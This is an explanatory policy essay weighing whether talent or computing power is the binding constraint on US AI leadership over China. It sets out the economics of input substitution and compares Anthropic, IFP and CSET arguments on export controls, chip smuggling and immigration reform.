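# Talent or compute: which limits national AI leadership

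## What it means for talent or compute to limit AI leadership

Developing advanced AI takes computing power and skilled people, and US policy analysts disagree about which matters more for keeping the US ahead. Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and it comes mainly from specialized chips in data centers. Talent means the researchers and engineers who develop AI, whether they trained at home or came from abroad. If compute is the limit, the government should concentrate on data centers and on export controls, which are legal limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or other technology to certain countries or buyers. If talent is the limit, it should put immigration rules and training first.

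Three organizations supply much of the argument. Anthropic builds frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time) and sells access to them under the name Claude. The Institute for Progress (IFP) is a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research group at Georgetown University.

Anthropic has a financial stake in policies that slow Chinese AI developers, because those developers compete with it. Anthropic (2025) told the White House that its customers range from Fortune 500 companies and government agencies to small businesses and consumers, and it has since submitted a draft registration to sell shares to the public. This stake doesn't make its claims false, but it is a reason to check them against evidence from other sources.

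"Leadership" can also mean several things. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, lists four fronts: who builds the most capable models, who puts AI to use at home, whose AI the rest of the world runs on, and who stays politically stable through the change. It ranks the first highest, and most of the talent-or-compute dispute is about that one. A country could build the most capable models and still fall behind in adoption, where the shortages may be different.

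### Binding constraints

Suppose a country has enough researchers to run 100 experiments a month but only enough chips to run 40, so it runs 40. Doubling its researchers would not change that, because the new people would have no chips to run their experiments on. Doubling its chips would let it run 80. Economists would call chips the binding constraint here, meaning the input whose shortage limits output now. More of that input raises output, while more of the others adds little.

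As a formula, with each input measured by the number of experiments it could support:

output = the smaller of compute and talent

The definition includes the word "now" because the limiting input can change. Once the country has enough chips for 100 experiments, researchers become the limit, and more chips add nothing until it hires more researchers. A government could spend several years successfully building data centers and then need a different policy for the next few years.

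An input can be the binding constraint without being the more important one. Without researchers, the country in the example would run no experiments, however many chips it owned. Anthropic writes that talent, data and algorithmic advances all matter but that each "is irrelevant if the compute is insufficient". That is correct in this example, but compute is also irrelevant if the talent is insufficient. Determining which input limits a real country requires evidence about how much of each it has.

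### When one input can replace the other

The example assumes that every experiment needs a fixed amount of both inputs, but real laboratories can partly trade one for the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu describe two views of how far talent can replace compute. On one view, a lab with many good researchers can design its experiments more carefully, choose better ones and try ideas at small scale first, so it needs less compute for the same progress. On the other, ideas eventually need testing at large scale, however clever the researchers are.

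A simple way to let the inputs partly replace each other is to multiply them and take the square root:

output = √(compute × talent)

Under this formula, a country with four times its rival's compute and the same talent gets only twice the output, since √4 = 2. The rival could match it with four times the talent. The country with researchers for 100 experiments and chips for 40 would raise its output by about 41 percent by doubling either input. An extra chip still adds more there than it would in a country with plenty of chips, but neither input is a hard limit. The sensible policy is to expand whichever input is cheaper to increase by a given percentage, even if the other is scarcer.

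The two cases differ in their elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Economists usually define it as the percentage by which a cost-minimizing lab would raise its ratio of compute to researchers if researchers became 1 percent more expensive relative to compute. An elasticity of zero means the lab can't shift at all, as in the first example, and an elasticity of one gives the square-root formula. Economists call the inputs complements when the elasticity is below one, because a shortage of either holds back the other, and substitutes when it is above one.

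Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula that covers the whole range. Writing C for compute, T for talent, σ for the elasticity and γ for the weight on compute, it is:

output = [γC^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)T^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

The formula is undefined at σ = 1 and σ = 0. It approaches the square-root rule as σ approaches 1, if the weights are equal, and the "smaller of the two" rule as σ approaches 0. The table applies the formula to a country with the same talent as its rival but more compute. It gives the two inputs equal weight and assumes that the rival has them in balance, with neither to spare. The figures are arithmetic and don't estimate the real value of σ.

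| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Output relative to rival, with 4 times the compute | Output relative to rival, with 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.98 |
| 1 (square root) | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 30.25 |

If a country has four times its rival's compute, it hardly matters whether the elasticity of substitution between talent and compute is 1 or 2. With a hundredfold advantage it matters a great deal, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the country's output can never reach twice its rival's, however many chips it buys. When the elasticity is low, which input to put first depends on which one the country lacks. A country short of chips can't make up the shortage with talented people, which supports export controls, while a country already rich in chips gains little from more of them unless it also adds people, which supports immigration.

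Few estimates of the elasticity exist for AI research, and Whitfill and Wu's are above or below one depending on how they set up the model.

A country can have enough compute for one use and too little for another. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between compute for training models, running experiments and running finished models (inference), and treats each as a possible bottleneck, along with data and human labor. Chips that are poor for one use may be good for another, so a single national total can be misleading.

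AI systems now do some of the research, which also complicates the distinction between talent and compute. Whitfill and Wu count total research labor as the human researchers plus the AI researchers that a lab's inference chips can run. If AI could do everything a human researcher does, a country could turn chips into talent, and the distinction would mostly disappear. If AI can do only part of the work, people still have to do the rest. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes this possibility, in which each further unit of inference compute may add less to research when inference compute grows much faster than human labor.

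### Three different questions

The debate often treats three questions as one: what limits US progress, what limits China's progress, and what would change the gap between them at the lowest cost. The answers can differ even in a simple model where talent and compute are used in fixed proportions.

Suppose the leading country has enough chips for 100 experiments a month but only enough researchers for 60, so it runs 60. Its rival has enough researchers for 100 but only enough chips for 40, so it runs 40. The leader runs 20 more experiments a month, and is limited by talent while its rival is limited by compute.

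| What the leader does | Leader's experiments | Rival's experiments | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Doubles its own chips | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Recruits researchers for 20 more experiments from the rival | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Cuts the rival's chips by 20 experiments' worth | 60 | 20 | 40 |

More data centers do not widen the leader's lead here, even though the rival is short of compute. Recruiting and export controls each double the lead. Recruiting raises the leader's output without hurting the rival, which had researchers to spare. Export controls reduce the rival's output and leave the leader's unchanged. Someone who cares about American progress for its own sake would prefer recruiting. Someone who mainly fears what the Chinese government would do with advanced AI might be content with either, and would choose by cost.

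The drawbacks of visa reform and chip controls are hard to compare because they differ in kind. Visa reform takes administrative effort and political capital. IFP, which supports chip controls, warned in its 2025 advice to the White House that broad bans could weaken US firms in restricted markets and eventually push supply chains away from US technology. There may also be easier ways to change the gap that involve neither talent nor compute directly. Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, lets a developer catch up with less compute and less original research than the leader needed. Anthropic wants the government to help stop Chinese companies from distilling American models, including its own.

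Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the claims are about different countries. In its paper, Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have "world-class talent" but lack compute. *Strengthening America's AI Workforce*, a joint comment by two CSET researchers, an IFP researcher and an immigration lawyer (Oschinski et al., 2025), says that the United States has a persistent shortfall of highly skilled AI professionals. Both claims could be right, but neither shows what would change the gap most cheaply, because that also depends on what each policy costs and how well it works in practice.

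### The 2025 request for comments

Many of these arguments reached the government through one consultation. On January 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order calling for an AI Action Plan to keep the United States dominant in AI. On February 6, the National Science Foundation published the *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The request invited anyone to submit up to 15 pages by March 15 on the "highest priority policy actions." It suggested about 20 topics, including chips, data centers, export controls, and education and workforce. The list did not include immigration, but respondents could raise any relevant subject.

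NITRD, the federal office that collected the responses, posted 10,068 after removing duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. IFP then used AI to extract the recommendations and sort them by topic. According to IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025), about 93 percent of the submissions came from individuals. Most of those were very short, and around 95 percent of them were about AI and copyright. IFP set the individual submissions aside and used the 721 from organizations, which contained 4,784 recommendations.

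| Topic in IFP's analysis | Recommendations | Share of the 4,784 |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 1,129 | 24% |
| Talent and immigration | 662 | 14% |
| Export controls | 194 | 4% |

The categories don't support a direct comparison between talent and compute, even though the talent figure is more than three times the export-control figure. The talent figure includes school curricula, retraining for workers who lose their jobs and hiring for the federal government, and IFP gives no separate count for immigration. Compute looks small only if export controls are counted alone, because the infrastructure figure includes data centers, power lines and chip factories. One recommendation can also fall under several topics, so the rows can't be added together. IFP found that most export-control recommendations were about making controls stronger or more effective, while many also asked for simpler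 licensing and less harm to American companies.

The counts record only what organizations chose to write about. An organization could ask for everything it wanted without saying what it would give up.

Several groups did ask for measures on both talent and compute. IFP's submission had separate parts on data centers, attracting "superstar AI talent" and improving export controls. It called access to chips the source of the largest American advantage over China and said the United States relies heavily on foreign-born talent to sustain its leadership. CSET recommended apprenticeships and scholarships, and export controls that are coordinated with allies and rigorously evaluated to see whether they work. According to a roundup by the law and policy journal Just Security, the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, wanted the government to act against chip smuggling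 and make it easier to hire foreign AI workers. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for tighter export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027 but made no proposal on immigration.

The Center for Data Innovation, also a think tank, did oppose the controls themselves. It argued in its submission that they often hurt American firms "without meaningfully slowing China's progress", as Just Security reported. But Anthropic, IFP and CSET disagree about which policy deserves the most money, staff and political effort when a government can't do everything at once.

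The White House published its plan on July 23, 2025. Its recommendations have no legal force. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, made its own comparison of the plan with the organizations' comments. It found that the plan took up their calls for worker training, energy and data centers, and went further than they had on export controls.

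## The case that compute matters most

Anthropic set out its fullest version of the compute argument in its May 2026 paper. It writes that Chinese labs have world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data, but lack chips and the revenue and capital to buy more. If that is right, compute is China's binding constraint, and restricting its chip supply slows its labs however good their researchers are.

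Yet Chinese models are only months behind American ones, a smaller gap than a severe chip shortage would suggest. Anthropic attributes this to the ways Chinese labs get around the shortage. Some use smuggled chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Other labs rent chips abroad. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Chinese labs also distill American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

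Smuggling almost certainly happens. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia, told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believes it does (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). The research group Epoch AI added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached the equivalent of almost 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the compute that China imported legally or made itself. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and the true total could be higher or lower.

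A quarter more compute would not bring China close to a country that has many times as much. Anthropic's explanation therefore depends heavily on rented chips and distillation, but its paper doesn't estimate how much either contributes.

Anthropic says the US and its allies may be able to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if they close these routes. The measures would reinforce each other because distillation also requires chips, so a lab with fewer chips can do less of it.

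### Why a compute lead might grow

A country short of chips could try to compensate with better algorithms, which get the same performance from less compute. But Anthropic calls such advances "a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it." Researchers discover them by running experiments on chips, and a better algorithm makes every chip more useful.

If two countries make the same efficiency gains, the ratio between their effective compute stays the same. Suppose one country has 10 units of compute and its rival has 1, and both find a method that doubles what each chip can do. They now have the equivalent of 20 and 2 units, still ten to one. The ratio grows only if the country with more chips also finds new methods faster. If its efficiency doubles every year and its rival's doubles every two years, after two years they have the equivalent of 40 and 2 units, or twenty to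 one.

The rival could bring the ratio back down to ten to one by learning the leader's methods from published papers, stolen files or researchers who change jobs. A compute lead compounds only if the leader can keep its discoveries to itself for a while.

"Not a substitute" is also a claim about the elasticity of substitution, which Whitfill and Wu's estimates leave unsettled. Anthropic expects compute to matter more as AI models do more of the research, since more chips can run more AI researchers. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the rest of the economy, arguing that even if Chinese models were just as good, the US could use its extra compute to run about ten times as many AI workers.

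Some of the historical evidence for export controls is weaker than it looks. Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) cites Epoch AI data showing that Chinese labs were catching up in training compute until late 2021. Since then, American labs have increased their training compute about fivefold a year and Chinese labs about threefold. Anthropic suggests that export controls caused the Chinese slowdown. But the US first banned sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so the ban may have prolonged the slowdown but can't have started it.

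### Where the figures come from

Anthropic writes that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. These numbers come from *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis by Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. McGuire multiplied the number of chips each company might make by the performance of each chip, using the companies' product plans.

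| Year | Nvidia's chips | Huawei's chips (high estimate) | Huawei's computing power as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5 million | 0.8 million | 5% |
| 2026 | 6.75 million | 2 million | 4% |
| 2027 | 10.125 million | 4 million | 2% |

In 2026 Huawei would make about 30 percent as many chips as Nvidia, but judging by the figures, its average chip would be only about a seventh as powerful as Nvidia's.

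McGuire chose these assumptions to favor Huawei. His figure for its 2025 production is double the highest public estimate. Under his middle assumptions, Huawei's share is under 3 percent and falls to 1 percent by 2027, so Anthropic could have quoted numbers that better supported its argument. But the comparison covers only what two companies make in a year, not the chips that China already has, imports or rents, or those that other companies make.

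Anthropic also says that with tighter controls the US would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. It attributes this to "one study" and doesn't say which year the figure describes or whether it counts new chips or all chips in use. Other estimates vary widely. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), put the US at 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China at 4.6 million. Two analyses by the Institute for Progress looked instead at compute added in 2026 under different policies on selling Nvidia chips to China. One covered the H200, an older but still powerful chip, and the other covered the B30A, a newer Blackwell-generation chip that Nvidia designed for China.

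| Source | Measure | Policy | US advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Number of AI chips, end of 2025 | Policy at the time | 3 times |
| Institute for Progress | Compute produced in 2026 | No exports or smuggling | 21 to 49 times |
| Institute for Progress | Compute produced in 2026 | Unrestricted H200 exports | 1.2 to 6.7 times |
| Institute for Progress | Compute obtained in 2026 | No exports or smuggling | 31 times |
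| Institute for Progress | Compute obtained in 2026 | B30A exports allowed | Less than 4 times |

The CSIS figure understates the gap in computing power, because American chips are better on average. The larger IFP figures are based on the unrealistic assumption of no smuggling. Even so, they suggest that American decisions about what to sell could change the lead severalfold.

### IFP's case for conditional controls

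In its submission to the White House, the Institute for Progress (IFP, 2025) called access to AI chips the "largest moat" between the US and China. It described the export controls that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces as the main and "perhaps only" obstacle to Chinese parity in AI capabilities. This claim is about what limits China, so it doesn't conflict with IFP's proposals to recruit more talent for the US.

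IFP proposed conditional controls to reduce what broad bans cost American companies. When BIS discovers a problem such as large-scale smuggling, it usually restricts more chips. Under IFP's proposal, BIS would still restrict more chips but would exempt those with features that make smuggling or misuse harder. Chip companies would then have a commercial reason to add those features.

IFP gave the example of a rule that let most foreign companies import up to 1,700 H100-class chips without a license. IFP calculated that a smuggler could set up 60 shell companies and order about 100,000 chips, as many as the largest data centers then under construction would hold. It proposed a much lower limit in countries with suspected smuggling hubs. Companies there could still buy up to 1,700 chips if those above the lower limit had a feature such as location reporting.

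Location reporting can reveal that a chip has been smuggled, but not who is using it remotely. If a Chinese lab rents chips in Malaysia, for example, the chips stay where the exporter said they would be.

### Policies that follow

If chip controls matter this much, BIS needs enough staff and money to enforce them. Both organizations asked for more funding for the agency. IFP pointed out that one smuggled shipment was worth almost twice BIS's budget for export enforcement, and that BIS had asked for only $32 million more for fiscal year 2025. IFP also suggested charging for some licenses and rewarding whistleblowers with money from fines.

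Security at AI labs is another priority, because a thief who steals a finished model doesn't need the chips that trained it. Anthropic (2025) warned in its March submission that the theft of a single frontier model could significantly harm the export control system. It asked for channels to share threat intelligence and for new security standards for AI data centers. IFP wanted the Defense Department to build a pilot data center that could withstand routine attacks by the most capable state hackers, which it said no AI training center could do at the time.

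Anthropic set its target of 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 because it projected that training one frontier model would by then take about 5 gigawatts. It also expected several companies to be training models at once and to need more power to run them for customers. Anthropic asked for faster permits and approvals for transmission lines. IFP proposed "Special Compute Zones" where the government would speed up permits and help finance power for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In return, companies would have to commit to strong security.

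As in the earlier example of the leader and its rival, these power projects widen the lead only if compute also limits the US.

Anthropic also wants a large lead because it would leave time for safety testing. It argues that when competitors are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models quickly and governments hesitate to regulate them. A lead over China makes caution easier but doesn't ensure it, because American labs also compete with each other. IFP noted that a company that spends enough on security to keep out Chinese state hackers risks falling behind its American rivals, and the same could be true of safety testing.

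Anthropic's 2026 paper, like the company's March 2025 submission, contains no proposal on immigration. In the paper's favorable scenario for 2028, top scientists keep moving to wherever companies are building the most advanced AI. A country that led in compute would then attract talent, although the scientists would still need visas.

### Where chip controls stand

US policy has moved in both directions since these submissions. CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) explains that the Trump administration began allowing H200 sales to China in January 2026, with what amounts to a 25 percent export fee. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, estimated that selling the maximum of 890,000 chips would raise China's total processing power by more than 250 percent over its projected 2026 level. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves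 to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licenses, though it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips in China last quarter.

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved to restrict remote access to chips, after Anthropic had complained in May that the export controls didn't cover it. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that since November 19, exporters have needed a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries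 under a US arms embargo.

"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the government's measure of chip power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together data centers that operate as a linked system, which makes it harder to stay under the limit by spreading chips across sites. Data centers that already serve these customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned operations.

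Congress is considering three more measures as part of the annual defense bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, reported the plan to include them in July.

| Bill | Main provisions, according to Faisal |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, targets remote access and gives Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
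| Chip Security Act | Requires location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment by the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron, and gives allies 150 days to align their controls |

The Chip Security Act would make chip tracking mandatory, whereas IFP proposed offering companies an exemption in return for it. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott endorsed the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval needed to add them to the defense bill, but they were not yet law as of December 4. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure from that year's defense bill.

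### Whether controls speed up China's chip industry

Denying China American chips gives Chinese companies a strong reason to make their own. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that this will eventually weaken American leadership and that selling chips to China can help preserve it. Huawei seems to be benefiting, and it expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion the year before, according to Tom's Hardware. Huang says that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen to zero. The Chinese government has also contributed to this shift by blocking imports of some Nvidia chips.

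Anthropic and IFP reply that China would build up its chip industry even without the controls. Its Made in China 2025 program and national chip investment fund began years before them. Selling chips to China could also help its labs far more than the controls help its chipmakers. McGuire estimates that three million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could produce domestically in a year until 2028 or 2029.

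Huawei's revenue is also a poor guide to how much computing power it can supply. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relies on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. In 2028 Nvidia would have about 11 times as much of this memory and get about 9 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its total output would be roughly 100 times Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of this memory, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

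The industry research firm SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about China's production of processor dies. It estimates that China could make tens of millions of Huawei dies a year if it devoted all its advanced manufacturing capacity to them. A die is only the processor inside a finished chip, which also needs memory. McGuire cites an earlier SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 complete chips, because it didn't have enough memory.

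For about the next two years, export controls probably deny China much more compute than they encourage it to make. The longer-term effect is harder to judge. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, and sales in a protected home market will help Huawei pay for further research. Anthropic expects transformative AI by 2028, so it puts great weight on the near term. Someone who expects the competition to last decades has more reason to worry that controls will strengthen China's chip industry.

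### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic has a financial stake in slowing its Chinese competitors, but people without that stake have reached similar conclusions about chips. McGuire worked from company plans and public production estimates, and IFP doesn't sell AI models. Some opponents of controls also have commercial interests. Senator Jim Banks said at the December hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill the year before. Self-interest also doesn't explain why Anthropic leaves out immigration, since an AI company would benefit from easier hiring too.

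The claims about distillation depend more on trusting Anthropic. Its paper cites a Chinese state-owned outlet and a former ByteDance researcher, both describing distillation as a shortcut that Chinese labs use, so there is little doubt that the practice exists. It is much less clear how many months of progress the labs gain from it. Anthropic also publishes no calculation for its 12-to-24-month lead, so that figure is the company's judgment of what its preferred policies could achieve.

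## The case that talent matters most

The talent argument is mainly about what limits research in the US, whereas the compute argument mainly concerns what holds China back. The most direct evidence for the talent argument is a CSET survey of American AI researchers about what constrained their own work. CSET ran the survey in the spring and summer of 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the field has changed a great deal since.

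### The 2022 survey

To find survey respondents for *Resource Democratization* (2024), Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues collected email addresses for 27,172 people at US institutions who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. They added 3,894 people from industry whose LinkedIn profiles showed a machine learning job or a technical role at one of 46 AI startups. Of these roughly 31,000 people, 410 completed the survey and 123 answered part of it, a response rate below 2 percent. Among those who completed it, 67 percent worked in academia, 29 percent in industry and 3 percent in government.

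Respondents rated how much several factors had contributed to their most significant recent project. They also chose what they would pay for first if their current project's budget doubled, and judged what had driven AI progress over the past decade and what would drive it over the next.

| Response | Talent | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very or extremely important to their most significant project | 90% | 52% | 51% |
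| First spending priority if their budget doubled | 52% | About 20% | About 20% |
| Strongly agree that more of it drove AI progress in the past decade | 32% | 59% | 47% |
| Strongly agree that more of it will drive progress in the next decade | 35% | 40% | 44% |

The talent column covers three different things: "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills" in the first row, hiring researchers or engineers in the second, and the number of researchers in the field in the last two. Nearly everyone valued skilled people on their own project, but only about a third strongly agreed that having more researchers would drive the field forward. A respondent could believe that a few excellent colleagues matter far more than thousands of additional researchers, a view that supports recruiting exceptional people more than expanding the workforce.

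Respondents rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute. But in the previous two years, 76 percent had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute, and respondents revised projects about as often for lack of compute as for lack of researchers. The heaviest users of compute worried most about having enough of it in the future.

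In its 2023 report on the survey, CSET concluded that talent is "in some ways" more important than compute for fostering AI research. It recommended combining compute policies with policies to develop talent. It also warned that restricting another country's compute may constrain some kinds of AI research more than others.

### Whether the survey applies to frontier models

Gelles and colleagues acknowledge that compute constrains progress on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, but they say this affects only a small minority of AI researchers. But that minority includes the people who build frontier models, and most of the dispute over national leadership is about those models.

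Few respondents worked near that scale. The survey's highest category was for projects that used more than 500,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). So few people chose it that the analysis merged it with the category below. A data center with 100,000 chips, about the size of the largest under construction in early 2025, can supply 500,000 GPU-hours in five hours.

Researchers also choose projects that fit the chips they have. One respondent described "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things." Someone who never proposes an experiment on 10,000 chips won't have to reject one, so the survey probably misses some of the research that a compute shortage prevents. It could miss the effects of a shortage of colleagues in the same way, although a professor can much more easily imagine hiring one more person than getting 10,000 chips.

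A research group's shortage can also differ from a country's. A professor with more money can hire someone from another American university, but that doesn't give the country more skilled people. The survey is good evidence that many ordinary AI projects in 2022 needed skilled people more than chips, but it is weak evidence about what limited the leading companies then, and weaker still about what limits them now.

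### CSET's forecast of slower compute growth

CSET had already argued for investing in talent on other grounds. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) started from OpenAI's finding that the compute used to train the largest models had doubled about every 3.4 months since 2012, and calculated what continuing that trend would cost at Google's cloud prices.

| Date | Cost of the largest model if the trend continued |
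|---|---|
| End of 2021 | More than $450 million |
| May 2023 | As much as finding the Higgs boson, about $13 billion |
| October 2024 | More than the Apollo program's annual cost, scaled to today's economy, about $450 billion |
| June 2026 | More than the whole US economy produces in a year |

Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, the last date would be delayed by less than a year. Lohn and Musser also pointed to the limited supply of chips and the difficulty of coordinating so many. They predicted that compute use would keep growing but that the trend would break within two to three years. Progress would then rely more on better algorithms, so they advised governments to attract and train researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power."

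The prediction that growth would slow was correct. Epoch AI found that growth at American labs has been fivefold a year since late 2021, which means a doubling roughly every five months. Over three years that is a 125-fold increase, compared with about 1,500-fold under the old trend.

The policy advice doesn't follow as easily. Labs that increase their compute 125-fold in three years are still competing on compute. If growth slows because chips are scarce and expensive, compute may constrain labs more than before, which gives an advantage to whichever country can get more of it. Slower growth favors talent only if extra compute has become less useful or better algorithms can substitute for it. As Anthropic points out, researchers also need compute to discover those algorithms.

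### The immigration case

In their joint CSET and IFP comment, Oschinski et al. make a different argument, based on how much American AI depends on people from abroad. They cite a CSET study of the 50 companies on Forbes magazine's 2019 list of promising American AI startups. The study found that 66 percent of the companies had an immigrant founder, and that 72 percent of those founders first came to the US on student visas.

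According to the comment's summary, immigrants founded two-thirds of the top AI startups, and the Institute for Progress makes the same claim in its submission. This overstates the finding, because a company with one immigrant founder may also have American-born founders. The list is also several years old and leaves out large companies such as Google because it covers only startups.

Foreign nationals also earned more than half of American science and engineering PhDs from 2015 to 2017. Of those who earned computer science PhDs in 2017, 87 percent said they intended to stay in the US. Oschinski et al. argue that long waits for green cards, which give permanent residence, could drive them away. In another CSET survey, a third of the AI PhDs who had left the US said immigration constraints were highly relevant to their decision. Easier visas might have kept some of them, but probably not most.

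Immigration rules also affect what researchers do if they stay in the US. Universities have easier access than companies to the H-1B visa, the main temporary work visa for skilled foreigners, so some researchers remain in academia when they would rather join or start a company. This can reduce commercial AI research in the US even if no researchers leave.

### Proposed remedies

An employer who wants to sponsor a foreign worker for a green card usually has to show that no qualified American is available. The process is shorter for jobs on Schedule A, a list of shortage occupations. In March 2025 the list covered nurses and physical therapists but no technology jobs, and the government hadn't updated it since the 1990s. Oschinski et al. want to add AI occupations. This would reduce delays and paperwork but wouldn't create more green cards, so AI workers would get some that now go to others.

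Another proposal is to renew visas inside the US. A researcher on a temporary visa who travels abroad may have to wait months to renew it before returning to work. The government renewed most visas domestically until 2004 and tried this again in a pilot program that ended in 2024. Resuming domestic renewals would help American labs get more work from people they already employ.

The US could also let more researchers settle permanently by using the more than 300,000 green cards that Congress authorized in earlier years but the government never issued. Oschinski et al. suggest making these available to AI workers.

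The most ambitious proposal is a Defense Department program to find and recruit the world's best AI researchers, including people at Chinese labs. Its model is Project Paperclip, which brought German scientists to the US after the Second World War. The department could start with the 100 visas already reserved for researchers on certain defense projects, of which it uses only about 30 percent.

Recruiting people from Chinese labs could also slow China, but if China is limited by chips, this would work only if those people were very hard to replace.

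### Whether dependence shows a shortage

A country can depend on foreign talent and still have enough of it. The US also depends on Taiwan to make most of its advanced AI chips, so dependence alone can't show which input is scarcer. Rising pay, unfilled jobs and projects waiting for staff would be better evidence of a talent shortage.

Oschinski et al. offer some evidence of a shortage of researchers. From 2015 to 2019, employment of computer research scientists in the US grew by 73 percent and their average pay by 27 percent, about four times as fast as pay nationally. When employment and pay both rise that quickly, demand is probably growing faster than supply. But these figures end before the current AI boom, and they don't compare the shortage of researchers with the shortage of chips.

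Dependence on foreign talent matters more when a government is considering new immigration restrictions. If more than half of new PhDs come from abroad, a sharp fall in arrivals could make talent the binding constraint, even if chips are the constraint today. The figures on founders and students therefore support the case against making immigration harder more than the claim that talent is already the scarcer input.

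### Priorities for government

If talent is the main constraint, immigration reform is the most urgent priority, because it can bring in researchers who are already trained. A new PhD student takes years to become a productive researcher, so new training programs would probably help little if transformative AI arrives by 2028, as Anthropic expects.

Research grants can work sooner, and they let each group buy whatever it lacks. When Gelles and colleagues asked what the government should provide, 325 respondents chose grants, 268 chose compute and 148 chose technical staff. One respondent argued that the government is bad at predicting what researchers will need and should let them decide. In its submission on the AI Action Plan, CSET asked for more federal funding for AI research at universities, national laboratories and nonprofits.

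Free computing time is less flexible. Lohn and Musser advised the National AI Research Resource, a federal program that gives researchers access to computing, to also teach people how to use modern AI systems. Gelles and colleagues worried that researchers who already used a lot of compute would be the quickest to claim any more the government offered, so a program meant to help everyone could widen the gap between them and other researchers.

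CSET recommended more money for technical apprenticeships and community colleges. These could help the country build data centers and use AI, but few apprentices will go on to design frontier models. CSET also proposed a scholarship program to bring AI talent into public service.

The government needs its own experts even if compute limits the private sector. The Institute for Progress wanted a federal team to test American and foreign models for national security risks, and noted that people with the necessary skills are rare. For this work it suggested the AI Safety Institute, as it was then called, which had flexible hiring rules and paid more than much of the government. But federal agencies would recruit from the same small group of people as the labs, so government hiring could worsen the shortage elsewhere in the short term.

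### Conflict with security rules

Export controls apply to knowledge as well as to chips. Under the "deemed export" rules, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the US can count as exporting it to that person's country. A lab may therefore need a license before a foreign employee can work on some projects.

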